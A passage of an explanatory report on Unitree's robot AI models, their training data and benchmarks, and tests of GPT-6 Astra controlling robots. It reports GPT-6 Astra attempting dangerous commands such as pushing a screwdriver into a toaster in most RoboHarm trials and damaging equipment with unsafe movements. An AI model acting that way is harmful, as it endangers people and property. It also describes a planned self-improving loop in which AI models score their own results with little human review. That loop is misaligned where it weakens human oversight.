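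Models trained on artificial data can also fail inside the simulator. Dewei Wang and colleagues trained two models on software-generated demonstrations and tested them in the same simulator, so the gap between simulation and reality played no part. The models succeeded 37% and 42% of the time, compared with 82% and 89% after training on human demonstrations. Adding generated demonstrations to the human ones brought no clear overall improvement. The amounts of data differed, and better software might improve the results, but they are a reason not to count every simulated hour as equal to an hour of human demonstration.

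When the researchers increased the number of human demonstrations from 10 to 50 per task, one model's average success on single-skill tasks rose from 33.0% to 69.8%. On tasks with several stages, its success stopped improving after about 30 demonstrations. These tests used familiar tasks. Results on new tasks suggest that robots need training data from a greater variety of tasks and places, as well as more hours of it.

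Goldberg proposes putting robots to work now on narrow jobs, using conventional engineering alongside AI, and collecting data as they work. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, which does this with parcel-sorting machines, so he has a financial interest in the idea. In four years those machines sorted more than 100 million parcels and recorded 22 years of data. That is about twice Wang Xiaogang's figure for the whole industry, so the two men are evidently counting different things. Roboticists still disagree about whether more data or more engineering is the better route, as The Robot Report noted in its coverage of Goldberg's article.

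Humanoid makers struggle to collect data from real work because a robot has to be fairly good at a job before anyone will let it do that job all day. Customers have thousands of Unitree's humanoids, but many of them perform rehearsed routines, which produce little data about picking up an unfamiliar mug.

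## What can Unitree's own AI models do?

Unitree's AI models can make a G1 humanoid do dozens of household tasks, such as folding towels, loading a dishwasher and taking out the rubbish, at least in the places where Unitree filmed them. How often the models succeed is much less clear. The company calls the family UnifoLM, and WLA-1.0 appears to be the newest model.

| Model | Date | Main purpose | Robot data used in training |
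|---|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM-WMA-0 | September 2025 | Predicting how a scene will change | Open-X collection and five Unitree datasets |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | January 2026 | Handling objects on instruction | About 340 hours, plus recordings of 12 tasks on a G1 |
| UnifoLM-OminiA-0.3 | July 2026 | Speech, visual questions and housework | Not reported |
| UnifoLM-X2-1.0 | September 2026 | Fighting | Not reported |
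| UnifoLM-WLA-1.0 | September 2026 | 64 tabletop and whole-body tasks | About 2,500 hours |

### How does a model turn an instruction into movement?

Suppose again that someone asks a robot to put a mug in the sink. A typical VLA on a humanoid works in five stages:

1. **Encoding.** Software divides the camera images into small patches. It converts each patch, and each word of the instruction, into a list of numbers.
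2. **Interpretation.** A vision-language model, which developers trained earlier on pictures and text, compares these lists and links the word "mug" to the patches that show the mug.
3. **Movement.** Another part of the network outputs the next short stretch of movement, such as where the hand should go and how far the fingers should close.
4. **Balance.** A separate policy may convert this into a target angle for every joint, so that the robot doesn't topple when it reaches out.
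5. **Motors.** A simple controller drives each joint towards its target angle.

The cameras then take new pictures and the cycle starts again.

Models differ most at the third stage. *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (Hong and Ren, 2026) analyses two models. One of them, OpenVLA, generates movement as a series of symbols, much as a chatbot generates words. Other models output the numbers directly.

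The last two stages run much faster than a person could follow. In *End-to-End Language-Action Model for Humanoid Whole Body Control* (2026), the policy sends a G1 new target angles for its 29 joints 50 times a second. The motor controller runs 200 times a second and calculates the turning force, or torque, for each joint:

torque = *K*p × (target angle − measured angle) − *K*d × joint speed

*K*p and *K*d are fixed numbers. The first term works like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second like a damper that slows it down. If *K*p is 40 and *K*d is 2, a stationary joint 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) short of its target gets 4 newton-metres of torque. At the same distance, a joint already turning towards the target at 1 radian per second gets only 2.

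This formula has no term for the mug. If the fingers hit the mug too early, the arm stops short of its target, and the controller keeps pushing until the policy changes the target.

Unitree's first VLA was UnifoLM-VLA-0. On 30 January, 环球网's *宇树宣布开源VLA大模型UnifoLM-VLA-0* (2026) reported its open release. The project page, *UnifoLM-VLA-0*, says Unitree started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model from Alibaba. Unitree trained this model further on skills such as locating objects in three dimensions and breaking a task into steps, and then on about 340 hours of robot recordings. It also trained the model to predict how a movement changes a scene and to infer which movement produced a given change.

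VLA-0 averaged 98.7% on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. But seven of the eight models in Unitree's comparison scored above 93%, so LIBERO no longer distinguishes them well. Unitree also recorded demonstrations of 12 kinds of task on a real G1 and reported that one model could "reliably complete all 12", even when something disturbed the robot. It did not report the number of attempts or the success rate.

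### What does a world model add?

A world model predicts the result of a movement, while a VLA can choose a movement without doing so. These predictions have two main uses, and Unitree built both into its first UnifoLM model, WMA-0.

Unitree began with a model that generates video, as it explains in Unitree's *UnifoLM-WMA-0* (2025). It trained the model on Open-X, an open collection of robot recordings, until it could take a picture and an instruction and generate a video of a robot carrying the instruction out. Training on five of Unitree's own datasets followed. The finished model runs in two modes:

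- **Simulation.** The model receives the current picture and a planned series of robot movements, and generates a video of what would follow. Developers can use such videos as artificial training data.
- **Decision-making.** The model predicts the coming interaction while the robot works, and passes the prediction to the part of the system that chooses movements.

Unitree published generated videos beside real ones. Close resemblance is encouraging, but not enough for training a robot to grasp things. A generated video can look realistic and still show a mug staying in a grip that would be too loose in reality, and a policy trained on it would learn that grip.

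Wang said in August 2026 that Unitree first tried world models based on video generation in early 2020, shelved them at the end of that year because of poor results, and returned to them in 2025, according to 雷峰网's *王兴兴上市后首次公开演讲* (2026). The 2020 date may be a slip or a transcription error, since video generators were very primitive then.

Many researchers now combine the two approaches in *world-action models*, which generate a video of the future and the robot's movements together. *UniFlowWAM* (2026) trained one on 24 simulated tabletop tasks for a humanoid and tested it on the same tasks. It succeeded in 56.4% of trials, compared with 52.1% for the released model it was based on. Jim Fan, who works on robotics at Nvidia, has declared VLAs dead and world-action models their successors, according to 智东西's *不只强在硬件！宇树6B具身大脑拿下7项开源SOTA，对标GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but the results so far don't justify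 such confidence.

Predicting whole videos also takes a lot of computation. *GigaWorld-Policy* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the need to reason about future images and movements together as one of two bottlenecks for world-action models. A robot can't react to a slipping mug while it waits for a detailed prediction of the whole kitchen.

Unitree's fighting demonstration of 7 September 2026, which used a model called X2-1.0, shows that a world model can run fast enough for some purposes. In a 38-second video, a G1 blocks a human boxer's punch, steps back from a kick, steadies itself and hits back. 电科技's *宇树开源了新大脑，机器人开始先预判再动手* (2026) reports that the robot has a few hundred milliseconds to perceive a blow, predict its path and respond, but that the opponent's moves and the ring were fairly controlled.

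### Speaking to the robot and tidying a meeting room

In his August speech Wang also described two pieces of work that bear more directly on housework.

One of Unitree's models generates movement from speech. Unitree used to train most of its robots' displays in advance, but with this model someone can tell the robot to hold both arms out level, walk forward a few steps and return to where it started. Software recognises the words and sends them to the cloud, where the model generates the movement. Other software checks the movement before sending it to the robot. The whole process takes several seconds. The same sentence can produce slightly different movements on different days, so the system is harder to test, because a safe result once doesn't guarantee a safe result the next time.

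On its own, this system only moves the body, but Unitree's other project handles objects. Wang said the robot would tidy a meeting room however someone had messed it up. A single model switched between the seven or eight tasks by itself and kept working despite some interference. The robot moved slowly and a little jerkily because the model had to work out each step as it went.

Unitree collected the data and trained the model mainly in that one meeting room. Tidying a random mess is harder than repeating a fixed routine because the robot has to cope with new arrangements of objects. But the room and probably most of the objects were familiar, so the demonstration is still some way from Wang's hope of a robot that tidies a room in a house it has never seen.

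### UnifoLM-OminiA-0.3

Unitree presented UnifoLM-OminiA-0.3 in a video on 20 July 2026. According to the company, one model handles speech, vision and movement for several household and care tasks, and the robot works without human control throughout. In the video, as IT之家's *宇树发布UnifoLM-OminiA-0.3模型，支持全模态交互理解* (2026) and 王 (2026), in *宇树科技发布UnifoLM-OminiA-0.3模型*, describe it, a G1:

- picks a cushion up from the floor, puts it on a sofa and names its colour
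- counts three boxes of medicine and identifies them as red, blue and yellow
- opens a drawer, and fetches the blue medicine box from the third level
- puts clothes in a laundry basket
- puts a plate in a dishwasher
- adjusts the height of a hospital bed, and stops at once when the user says "stop"

The combination is more interesting than any single task. To fetch the blue box, the robot has to match a spoken phrase to something it sees, then move its arm and body to get it. A person can also interrupt the robot, which a rehearsed routine doesn't allow.

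The medicine task is easier than it looks because each box has its own colour. A carer often has to tell apart two white boxes by their labels, and choosing the wrong one could hurt someone.

Neither IT之家 nor 王 reports how the model works, what data Unitree trained it on or how often it succeeds. A month later, Wang partly explained how it works. He said a demonstration with the same three medicine boxes extended the speech-to-movement system by adding a multimodal model (one that handles several kinds of input, such as images and sound) and the ability to carry out tasks. He didn't name the model, but it was almost certainly OminiA.

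If OminiA also relied on the cloud, the delay would matter when someone told it to stop raising the bed. At 2 centimetres a second, the bed would rise another 6 centimetres if "stop" took three seconds to work, perhaps with someone's arm caught against a table. The robot in the video stopped at once, so Unitree had probably either shortened the delay or sent "stop" by a faster route.

OminiA's training data also have to be inferred. By May 2026 Unitree had posted 64 datasets on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. They include recordings of G1s picking up pillows, putting clothes into a basket, loading plates into a dishwasher and picking up medicine, which closely match the tasks in the video. If Unitree trained OminiA on these recordings or similar ones, the video mostly shows familiar tasks, on which success rates are much higher than on new ones.

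A video also can't show how many attempts the robot needed. A robot that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. There is no evidence that Unitree filmed OminiA repeatedly and showed only a success, but the video alone can't rule that out.

### UnifoLM-WLA-1.0

Unitree announced UnifoLM-WLA-1.0 on 10 September 2026 as a fully open release, according to 凤凰网科技's *宇树科技开源UnifoLM-WLA-1.0具身基座模型* (2026). WLA stands for "world-language-action". The model has about 6 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and covers 54 tabletop tasks and 10 whole-body tasks. It can control a two-finger gripper or either of two kinds of robotic hand.

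Unitree built it in stages, starting with UnifoLM-ER-1, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model based on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-4B. Unitree trained this model on more than 5 million examples of tasks such as pointing to a place in an image, locating objects in three dimensions and answering questions that require several views of a room. The training data also included general images and text so that the model would keep its broader abilities.

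Unitree then taught the model to predict change. When a robot folds a towel, only the towel, the arms and the newly uncovered part of the table look different afterwards. Predicting the full video would also use computing power on unchanged areas such as the walls. To find the areas that changed in its recordings, Unitree used optical flow, which measures how each part of an image moves from one frame to the next. It compressed each set of changes into a fixed number of symbols and trained the model to predict those symbols from the current picture, together with the task or the planned movement.

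This is a sensible saving, but it should be greatest when the robot works at a table, because when a humanoid walks, its head camera moves too, and almost everything in the picture shifts unless the software corrects for it.

Unitree treated movements similarly. It divided them into the position and angle of the hand, the joints of the gripper or fingers, and the joints of the lower body, and converted each into symbols by *residual vector quantisation*, which starts with a rough value and then adds finer corrections. Suppose the hand should be 37.4 centimetres from the body. The nearest value on a coarse list might be 40, a finer list might supply a correction of −3, and an even finer one +0.5. The total is 37.5 centimetres, 1 millimetre off. The real method does this for whole stretches of movement instead of single distances.

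The symbols for all three groups share the same time steps, so the model can learn how the groups move together, such as how the legs should shift when an arm reaches down to a sofa. The symbols suit a language model but are too coarse to control a motor, so Unitree added an "action expert", a separate network that converts the model's output into continuous movement.

### How much data did Unitree use?

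Unitree trained WLA-1.0 on about 2,500 hours of robot recordings, more than seven times the 340 hours used for VLA-0. They include recordings from Unitree's own open datasets and from public collections such as HIW-500, for which people remotely operated G1s in real homes for more than 500 hours. If Unitree used all of HIW-500, about a fifth of the recorded hours came from real homes, which should help the model more than further hours in one laboratory.

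Other companies have far more training data. Xiaomi's robotics team trained Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on over 100,000 hours of real-world movement recordings, according to the title of its paper as listed in *UniWAM* (2026). That is 40 times Unitree's total, although "real-world" recordings may not all come from robots.

Unitree is trying to catch up. It plans to put nearly half of the money from its stock market listing into AI models for robots, according to 金融界's *宇树科技开源人形机器人基础模型，可驱动机器人完成64项全身移动和桌面操作任务* (2026), which the site labels as AI-generated. Its rivals are also moving quickly. Agibot released two models the day before WLA-1.0 came out, and Noetix, another Chinese humanoid maker, released one on 8 September and a second a week later.

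### How well does WLA-1.0 work on a real robot?

Unitree published videos of real robots doing all 64 tasks, including making a bed, taking food from a microwave, charging a battery, tidying a pencil case and putting folders in a cabinet.

One of the longest tasks is taking out the rubbish. The G1 walks to a coffee table, picks up a water bottle and bends down to drop it into a bag. It lifts the bag with its right hand, passes it to the left and walks to a pedal bin. It presses the pedal with its right foot, holds the lid open with its right hand and drops the bag in with its left. Standing on one foot while using both arms is difficult for a humanoid, and this task draws on Unitree's long experience with balance as well as its newer work on handling objects.

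Doing all this with one model is an achievement, because the same parameters have to control fingers and legs, and learning one task must not make the model worse at another. Developers have often trained a separate model for each task instead.

The reports don't show how reliable the model is. 电科技, 智东西 and 财经网's *7项评测领先开源模型，宇树科技开源具身基座模型让人形机器人“理解世界* (2026) all give the number of tasks as 64, but none gives a success rate for any of them or describes a test on other tasks. At least one of the tabletop videos plays at double speed, so the robot in it moves at half the speed shown.

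Unitree's claim that WLA-1.0 generalises across tasks and types of hand means that one model can do many tasks and use different hands. Wang's ChatGPT moment also requires success in unfamiliar places, which the 64 filmed tasks can't show. All the tests used Unitree's own G1, so there is no evidence yet about how the model performs on other makers' robots.

Even Unitree's newer robots may need more training data. On 14 September the company launched the G1+, which has a neck that moves in two directions, different cameras and stronger motors in the shoulders and waist. The model would receive different images and control different motors, which could widen the mismatch between the model and the robot until Unitree collects new recordings.

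### What do the benchmark scores measure?

The figures Unitree has promoted most come from its reasoning model, ER-1. ER-1 beat all the open models in Unitree's comparison on 7 of 16 benchmarks of perception and understanding. It also beat GPT-6 Astra on some benchmarks, scoring 82.0 to Astra's 69.0 on Where2Place and 88.9 to 83.3 on EmbSpatial.

The scores are only roughly comparable. Unitree took some from other developers' reports and papers and got others by running the models itself, so the test conditions may have differed. Its figure for BLINK, another of the seven, averages only two parts of that benchmark.

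Where2Place tests whether a model can pick out a suitable place for an object in a picture, so even a fair comparison wouldn't measure success at a task. For the mug, a good answer is a point on the empty bottom of the sink. The robot would still have to judge how far away that point is, grip the mug, carry it past the tap and let go at the right height.

Suppose a robot manages all of this half the time when the model picks the right place, and never when it picks the wrong one. A model that picks correctly 82% of the time would complete 41% of tasks, and one that does so 69% of the time would complete 34.5%. The 13-point lead in the benchmark would shrink to 6.5 points in the kitchen. If the robot succeeded only one time in ten after a correct pick, the lead would be 1.3 points.

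A model's success can depend heavily on the physical part of a task. In tests on a real robot arm by Robocurve, an independent benchmark, GPT-6 Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a puzzle piece into its slot only 10% of the time, 财经网 reported. Both tasks require the model to find an object and a destination, but fitting the puzzle piece takes far more precise movement.

The scores are also for ER-1, not the complete WLA-1.0. Unitree trained the model further to predict changes and movements, which could have improved or worsened its spatial judgement.

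A benchmark of task success has to score what the robot does. In RoboDojo, Chen and colleagues include eight tasks with instructions the model has not seen before, though it has trained on the required skills in other contexts. A result for WLA-1.0 on tasks like these would be much better evidence about the ChatGPT moment than another point on Where2Place.

### Can outsiders check the results?

An open release should let other researchers answer these questions for themselves, but Unitree called this one "fully open" too early. The first files appeared on 11 September. By 14 September researchers could download the reasoning model, the main network's weights (trained parameters) and some of the data. Unitree still listed the base version of WLA-1.0 and the code for training it on new tasks as future releases, according to 电科技. At that point outsiders could check how well the model interpreted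 a scene, but they didn't yet have everything they needed to test how well it moved a robot. Unitree did not include X2-1.0, the fighting model, in the release.

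## Can general-purpose models such as GPT-6 run a robot?

GPT-6 Astra can control a robot arm without training for the task, and in the laboratory it rarely fails at simple pick-and-place tasks. But it is slow, and it fails at most tasks that need precise or fast movement. Wang shortened his forecast mainly because of GPT-6, so these results are a good check on his reasoning.

### What did Unitree's demonstration show?

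Unitree ran the tests itself and gave the model only prompts, according to 36Kr. In one test, a robot painted a picture, changing paint and washing its brush as it worked. This surprised the engineers, who had programmed neither action. Wang, quoted in DoNews's *王兴兴：尽可能相信AI，我真的很害怕浪费每一天* (2026), said the model saw a nearby tray for rinsing brushes, cleaned the brush there and went on painting. In the other test, a robot recognised a Go board and placed stones on it accurately.

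36Kr and 极客公园 don't name the robot used in the tests, or report the number of attempts or the amount of human help. The demonstration therefore shows that GPT-6 can do these things, but not how often it succeeds.

It is also unclear from the phrase "zero training" how Unitree connected the model to the robot. If the engineers supplied a command that moved the hand to a chosen point on the board, the model wouldn't have had to work out how to move the hand there, and supplying that command wouldn't count as training.

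The lines on a Go board are a little over two centimetres apart, so a stone has to land within about a centimetre of the right point. That takes more precision than dropping a block into a bowl, but much less than plugging in a charger. Washing a brush takes less precision than placing a stone, since the brush can enter the water almost anywhere. The washing is more impressive as planning, because the model worked out for itself that the brush needed washing and what the tray was for.

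### Two ways to connect a model to a robot

A general-purpose model can act as a planner that calls ready-made movement skills. Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes how engineers gave Gemini Robotics, Google's AI model for robots, a set of commands for the four-legged robot Spot, such as one for putting an object down. They also told the model in plain language that Spot's front cameras were too low to photograph raised surfaces. The model then followed a handwritten list on a whiteboard by choosing one command after another, while Spot's own software controlled the robot's movements.

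Alternatively, the model can output the movements itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested GPT-6 Astra in this way on simulated pairs of arms. Each turn went as follows:

1. The model received pictures from three cameras, the positions of both hands and the number of steps left.
2. It chose a target position and angle for one or both hands, and how far to open the grippers.
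3. Conventional software rejected impossible targets and calculated the joint movements for the others.
4. The arms moved, and the model learned how far each hand had ended up from its target.

The model had up to 100 turns per attempt.

Some systems combine a general-purpose model with a learned robot policy. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), a paper from the Chinese robot maker Galbot, describes one such system. The learned policy, π0.5, proposed each short series of movements, and GPT-6 Astra either accepted the proposal or replaced it with its own.

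How a model is connected to a robot can matter as much as which model is used. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reports that on a task that required repeating a sorting sequence, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 36% of the time when it controlled the hands directly and 98% of the time in a different agent setup.

### How often does GPT-6 succeed?

Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra 2,100 times on the 42 simulated tasks in RoboDojo. It succeeded 22.48% of the time, more often than any of the 40 robot policies on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded 0.88% of the time with the same connection. This 25-fold improvement is the best evidence for Wang's shorter timetable, because robot makers did nothing to cause it. The comparison with the robot policies is less fair, since the general-purpose models also received a written description of each task and how it was scored.

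Results on a real robot were similarly mixed. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra five tasks on a two-armed robot, with five attempts at each. The model put a block in a bowl every time, but never grasped a mango that was too long for the gripper and lay beside a peach.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra alone | Robot policy alone | Both together | Source |
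|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, all 42 tasks (simulated) | 22% | 19% (best of 40) | Not tested | Zhang and colleagues |
| RoboDojo, 10 tasks (simulated) | 26% | 16% | 48% | Galbot Team |
| RoboLab, 10 tasks, mostly picking and placing (simulated) | 98% | 36% | 92% | Galbot Team |
| RoboCasa, 15 kitchen tasks with a mobile robot (simulated) | 33% | 23% | 39% | Galbot Team |
| Five tasks on a real two-armed robot | 40% | Not tested | Not tested | Zhou and colleagues |

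The learned policy, π0.5, helps most when its training suits the task. It had been trained on the ten RoboDojo tasks, and adding it nearly doubled GPT-6 Astra's success rate there. Adding it made results slightly worse on RoboLab, whose tasks it had not been trained on. The RoboCasa test included five tasks that combined skills in ways new to π0.5. On these, GPT-6 Astra completed 14 of 25 trials alone and nine with π0.5, while π0.5 alone completed one. A general-purpose model may therefore contribute most on unfamiliar tasks, which are the ones that matter for the ChatGPT moment.

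These results come from simulators and laboratories. When Nguyen and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra at unfamiliar real sites, it succeeded no more than 13% of the time in any task category.

Google's newest models are harder to judge. 智东西 gives the slogan for Gemini Robotics 2, "one brain for any robot", but no success rates. According to 财联社's *物理AI进入爆发前夜？王兴兴、黄仁勋齐发声* (2026), the Chinese broker CITIC Securities credits Gemini 4, Google's general-purpose model, with progress in robot planning and spatial perception, also without figures. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, found that an older model, Gemini 3.1, could write a good program for balancing a Unitree Go2 robot dog but was much worse at controlling the motors directly.

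### Speed

A model used as a planner needs to run only between skills, because faster software handles balance and movement within each one, while a model that outputs movements has to run every few centimetres. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra took an average of 7.8 minutes per attempt at a set of simple simulated tasks, about nine times as long as specialised robot models. On RoboDojo it took 28 minutes.

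The problem is clearest in walking. Berman and colleagues estimated that balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 decisions a second, but the models they tested made one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The Galbot team asked GPT-6 Astra to plan the body movements of a simulated G1, which a separate controller then carried out. For 30 seconds of walking, the model needed 250 calls averaging 39.86 seconds each, or about 2 hours 46 minutes in total. The simulator paused during each call, which is impossible in the real world. With GPT-6 Astra, the robot failed to reach its goal in all five attempts, while a specialised motion planner got it there in 13 seconds.

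Combining the two kinds of model saves some computing. Over 50 RoboDojo attempts, GPT-6 Astra used 1,132 million tokens (the small units in which a model reads and writes) on its own and 625 million with π0.5. The combined system also succeeded more often, so it used 26 million tokens per success instead of 87 million.

### Precision and sight

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only 4% of trials on RoboDojo's precision tasks, compared with about 31% on its generalisation tasks. It never succeeded at inserting tubes into a rack, which the best robot policy did 59% of the time. Zhou and colleagues ran a broader set of 164 simulated tasks and found success rates of 73% on tasks that depend on understanding the instruction and 36% on those that demand precision. Part of that gap arises because the figures combine benchmarks of unequal difficulty, but the success rate on precision tasks was still 14 to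 29 percentage points lower in each of the four benchmarks that tested both.

A planner can't do a task the robot has no skill for, and it is only as precise as the skills it calls. If the robot has a well-tested skill for plugging in a charger, for example, the planner just has to choose when to use it.

Errors in judging distance may explain some of the imprecision. In three examples Zhou and colleagues examined, GPT-6 Astra's distance estimates were off by an average of 1.9, 3.4 and 3.8 centimetres. With errors that large, a gripper with one centimetre to spare on each side of a mug would often hit it. When the researchers gave the model exact distances for everything in view, its success rate on four hard tasks rose from 47.5% to 67.5%. Some failures that look like trouble with contact therefore begin with a misjudged distance. But about a third of the attempts still failed, so misjudged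 distances don't explain all the failures.

Touch made a bigger difference on tasks that depend on contact. On five simulated tasks, such as plugging in an HDMI cable, the model's success rate rose from 14% with cameras alone to 50% when it also received written measurements of the forces on the gripper. In one case it backed off when the force rose, corrected the angle and tried again.

Zhou and colleagues also found that a single demonstration of a similar task raised success on the real robot from 10 of 25 attempts to 20 of 25. But when Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra one demonstration from a different arrangement of the same task, its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9%, or to 12.9% if the demonstration was in text. They suspect the model may have copied positions from the example that were wrong for the new scene. The two studies used different tasks and kinds of demonstration,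 so it isn't yet clear when one demonstration will help, or whether an owner could teach a robot a new job that way.

### Recovery from error

GPT-6 Astra can often detect that something has gone wrong. In eight scenes where it had picked up the right object, Zhang and colleagues randomly shifted every movement by an average of 10 centimetres, and it still succeeded in three. In tests by Cortex AI Research, the model detected that a microwave door hadn't closed and that a pipette had no tip, and corrected both, according to Huxiu's *王兴兴低估了AI，梁文锋开始重估机器人* (2026).

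A planner can also detect a failure, but it can usually only call the same skill again or try another. A model that controls the hand directly can change the grip or the angle. A combined system can do both, but the general-purpose model has to intervene only when the policy needs correcting. In the July study by Berman and colleagues, every model supervising a VLA did worse on familiar tasks than the VLA alone, because it overrode good suggestions. GPT-6 Astra's better results with π0.5 two months later may reflect a better model, although the policy and tasks were also different.

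GPT-6 Astra made some mistakes that it could not undo. It knocked over a tower while reaching for the next block, and on the real robot it toppled a shelf. Zhang and colleagues stopped their own tests on real robots after the model's unsafe movements damaged equipment.

The model also rarely refuses dangerous instructions. In a test called RoboHarm, researchers told it, for example, to push a metal screwdriver into a toaster or mix bleach with ammonia. It attempted the action in 97 of 100 trials, completed it in 60 and refused on safety grounds in only two, Huxiu reports. Robots that once failed at such tasks because they were clumsy will become more dangerous as they improve, unless developers also make them better at refusing.

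### Are planning and navigation largely solved?

Wang said in October that large models had "in a sense" already solved planning and navigation, but that robots still made mistakes in hands-on work. He said picking up an object is fairly easy, while assembling precise parts is much harder. The tests support him on hands-on work, but he overstates the progress on planning and navigation.

GPT-6 Astra navigates well in simulation. Using a single forward camera and no map, it reached the goal in 92% of 50 trials on one set of written directions and 78% on another, ahead of every specialised navigation model the Galbot team ran on the same routes. It was less efficient when it had to search for an object. In one set of buildings it succeeded 56% of the time, but took so many detours that its score fell to 22% once the researchers adjusted for distance. The simulated robots moved in fixed steps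 of 25 centimetres and turns of 30 degrees, so the tests did not cover the difficulties of real walking.

Real buildings have been harder than simulated ones. Berman and colleagues asked several models to steer a Go2 robot dog once around an office corridor, and all of them failed. Some missed a turn, and others acted as if they had turned when they hadn't. In another test, the target was reflected in a glass door, and Grok 4.1 Fast sent the robot charging at the door. GPT-6 Astra is newer than those models and might do better, but good results in simulated buildings don't establish that it would.

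GPT-6 Astra is good at planning what should happen, such as which object goes where and in what order, but worse at predicting how one movement will affect the next. Its steps can therefore be sensible but impossible for a particular arm in a particular setting. When told to put a bowl in a drawer, it opened the drawer first, which blocked the arm's way to the bowl. While fitting a block into a cup, it turned the wrist so far that the arm could no longer make the final movement.

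### Who supplies the brain, and who the body?

If companies such as OpenAI and Google keep supplying better and cheaper AI for robots, the advantage will go to whoever can make reliable hardware most cheaply and in the largest numbers. 极客公园 sees this as the business logic behind Wang's faith in AI, since manufacturing is what Unitree does best. Wang named large-scale hardware production as his top priority. Unitree makes tens of thousands of robots and hundreds of thousands of joint motors a year, but he thinks widespread use will require at least ten million robots a year.

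The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that good AI models will be easy to buy and good robot bodies will remain hard to make. At present, the models differ greatly in ability. In the RoboDojo tests by Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek-Flash, a Chinese model, succeeded in only 1.92% of its trials, less than a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's rate. While one company's model is that far ahead, the company can charge a high price for it or favour particular robot makers. Unitree also has many rivals in making bodies, including Agibot, which already ships more humanoids than Unitree.

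Investors also value companies that make only the robot's brain. Skild AI, which develops models for many kinds of robot, raised $1.4 billion in January 2026 at a valuation of over $14 billion, Huxiu reports. The Huxiu article argues that companies that offer only a body will be easy to compare with one another, while those that can also connect the best models, collect data from working robots and support customers will be in a stronger position.

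Wang told the Hangzhou conference that it was unrealistic for a company as new as Unitree to build the same models as the world's leading AI developers. Unitree will keep developing its own robot models, such as WLA-1.0, and work with large-model companies in China and abroad. DeepSeek has become a strategic investor in Unitree, and the two have signed a memorandum to cooperate on general AI, robots and large models.

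The test results support this mixed approach for now. A general-purpose model can interpret an instruction and choose what to do, but it needs specialised software for walking and often for physical contact. In an earlier test of household tasks, Physical Intelligence found that its robot model succeeded 52% of the time on average, while a standard vision-language model without the same robot training completed none of them. Unitree's experience in controlling legs and its growing collection of robot recordings are therefore still useful, even if another company supplies the planner.

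That could change if general-purpose models also learn to handle contact. Unitree would then have to rely much more on its hardware, and its partners might become its competitors. DeepSeek is preparing to lead an investment in Winverse AI, a start-up that develops AI for robots, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is considering setting up his own robotics team.

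## How is Unitree's self-evolving system meant to work?

In Unitree's planned self-evolving loop, AI models would do much of the trial and error that robot engineers do now. A model would write control code, train it in simulation and test it on a real robot, then use the scores from that test to guide its next attempt. Unitree has begun to assemble the loop but has not published any results from it.

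### From a lunch in August to "V1" in October

Wang first presented the idea on 19 August 2026, at a thank-you lunch after Unitree's stock market debut, according to 雷峰网. The next day he explained it at the World Robot Conference in Beijing and called it *yuyan*, or "pre-research", the exploratory work done before a company commits to a product. On 22 October he told CCTV that the loop was gradually being set up. 36Kr calls the system "Physical AI Robot Self-Evolution V1" and describes it as still under development.

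Wang said in August that programmers had used AI heavily for several years but robot developers had used it much less. Engineers still spend a great deal of time collecting data, training the robot and adjusting the result for each new skill, 36Kr notes, and a skill that works in the laboratory may need adjusting again elsewhere. In October, Wang gave a more specific aim, saying Unitree was trying to use the loop to fix the mismatch between model and robot, according to 东方财富网.

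### The steps of the loop

Wang's August speech and October interviews describe the same cycle:

1. People give the system rules, constraints, tools and lessons from their own experience.
2. A leading AI model searches the internet for recent papers, good research results and open-source code.
3. A coding agent writes control code for the robot.
4. The code runs in simulation, where the system trains and checks it.
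5. A real robot runs the result.
6. AI models and people score the robot's performance. The scores go back to the coding agent, which revises the code.

Wang called this the simplest example and said the real system would be more complicated.

The control code could take at least two forms. For a skill such as walking, the agent might write a reinforcement learning program, including the reward function, and use it to train a policy in simulation. Wang said coding agents were already fairly good at programming many simple algorithms of this kind. The code could also call a large model while the robot is working, as Unitree did when it used GPT-6 to paint a picture.

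The loop would score attempts both in simulation and on the real robot. In simulation, the reward function automatically scores every attempt, perhaps millions of them, and the policy learns from those scores. The real robot makes far fewer attempts, and AI models and people judge whether it did the job. If a policy scores very well in simulation but fails on the real robot, the coding agent can rewrite the reward function or change the simulation.

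Wang seems to give people a smaller role in his October account than in his August one. In August he stressed human judgement, because a person can easily tell a good result from a bad one. In October he said the model would write its own code and collect its own data, while people would only need to give it an occasional push, tick a box or offer some feedback. According to CCTV's report, either models or people evaluate the results, so some rounds could run without a person checking the results.

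### What would improve, and what would stay the same?

The loop can improve the control code and the trained policy. It can also make the simulation more accurate and build a library of finished skills and a record of what failed.

The loop can't improve the robot's body. If a shoulder motor is too weak to lift a full bucket, better code may let the robot lift it in an easier way, but it won't make the motor stronger. The loop also doesn't change the outside AI model unless Unitree or the model's developer trains it on the results, and Wang hasn't said that either will.

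"Self-evolving" therefore overstates what the system does. AI researchers usually use "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI that helps build better AI, which can then do the same work even better. Unitree's coding agent improves the robot's policy, but this doesn't improve the agent itself. If the outside model, robot and tools stayed the same, progress would probably slow once the agent had tried its best ideas. A record of earlier experiments would delay that slowdown by helping the agent avoid repeating its mistakes.

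### Wang's four reasons for building it

Wang gave four reasons to expect the loop to keep improving. 电子产品世界's *从展品走向产品，王兴兴预判人形机器人的下一个十年* (2026) reports all of them.

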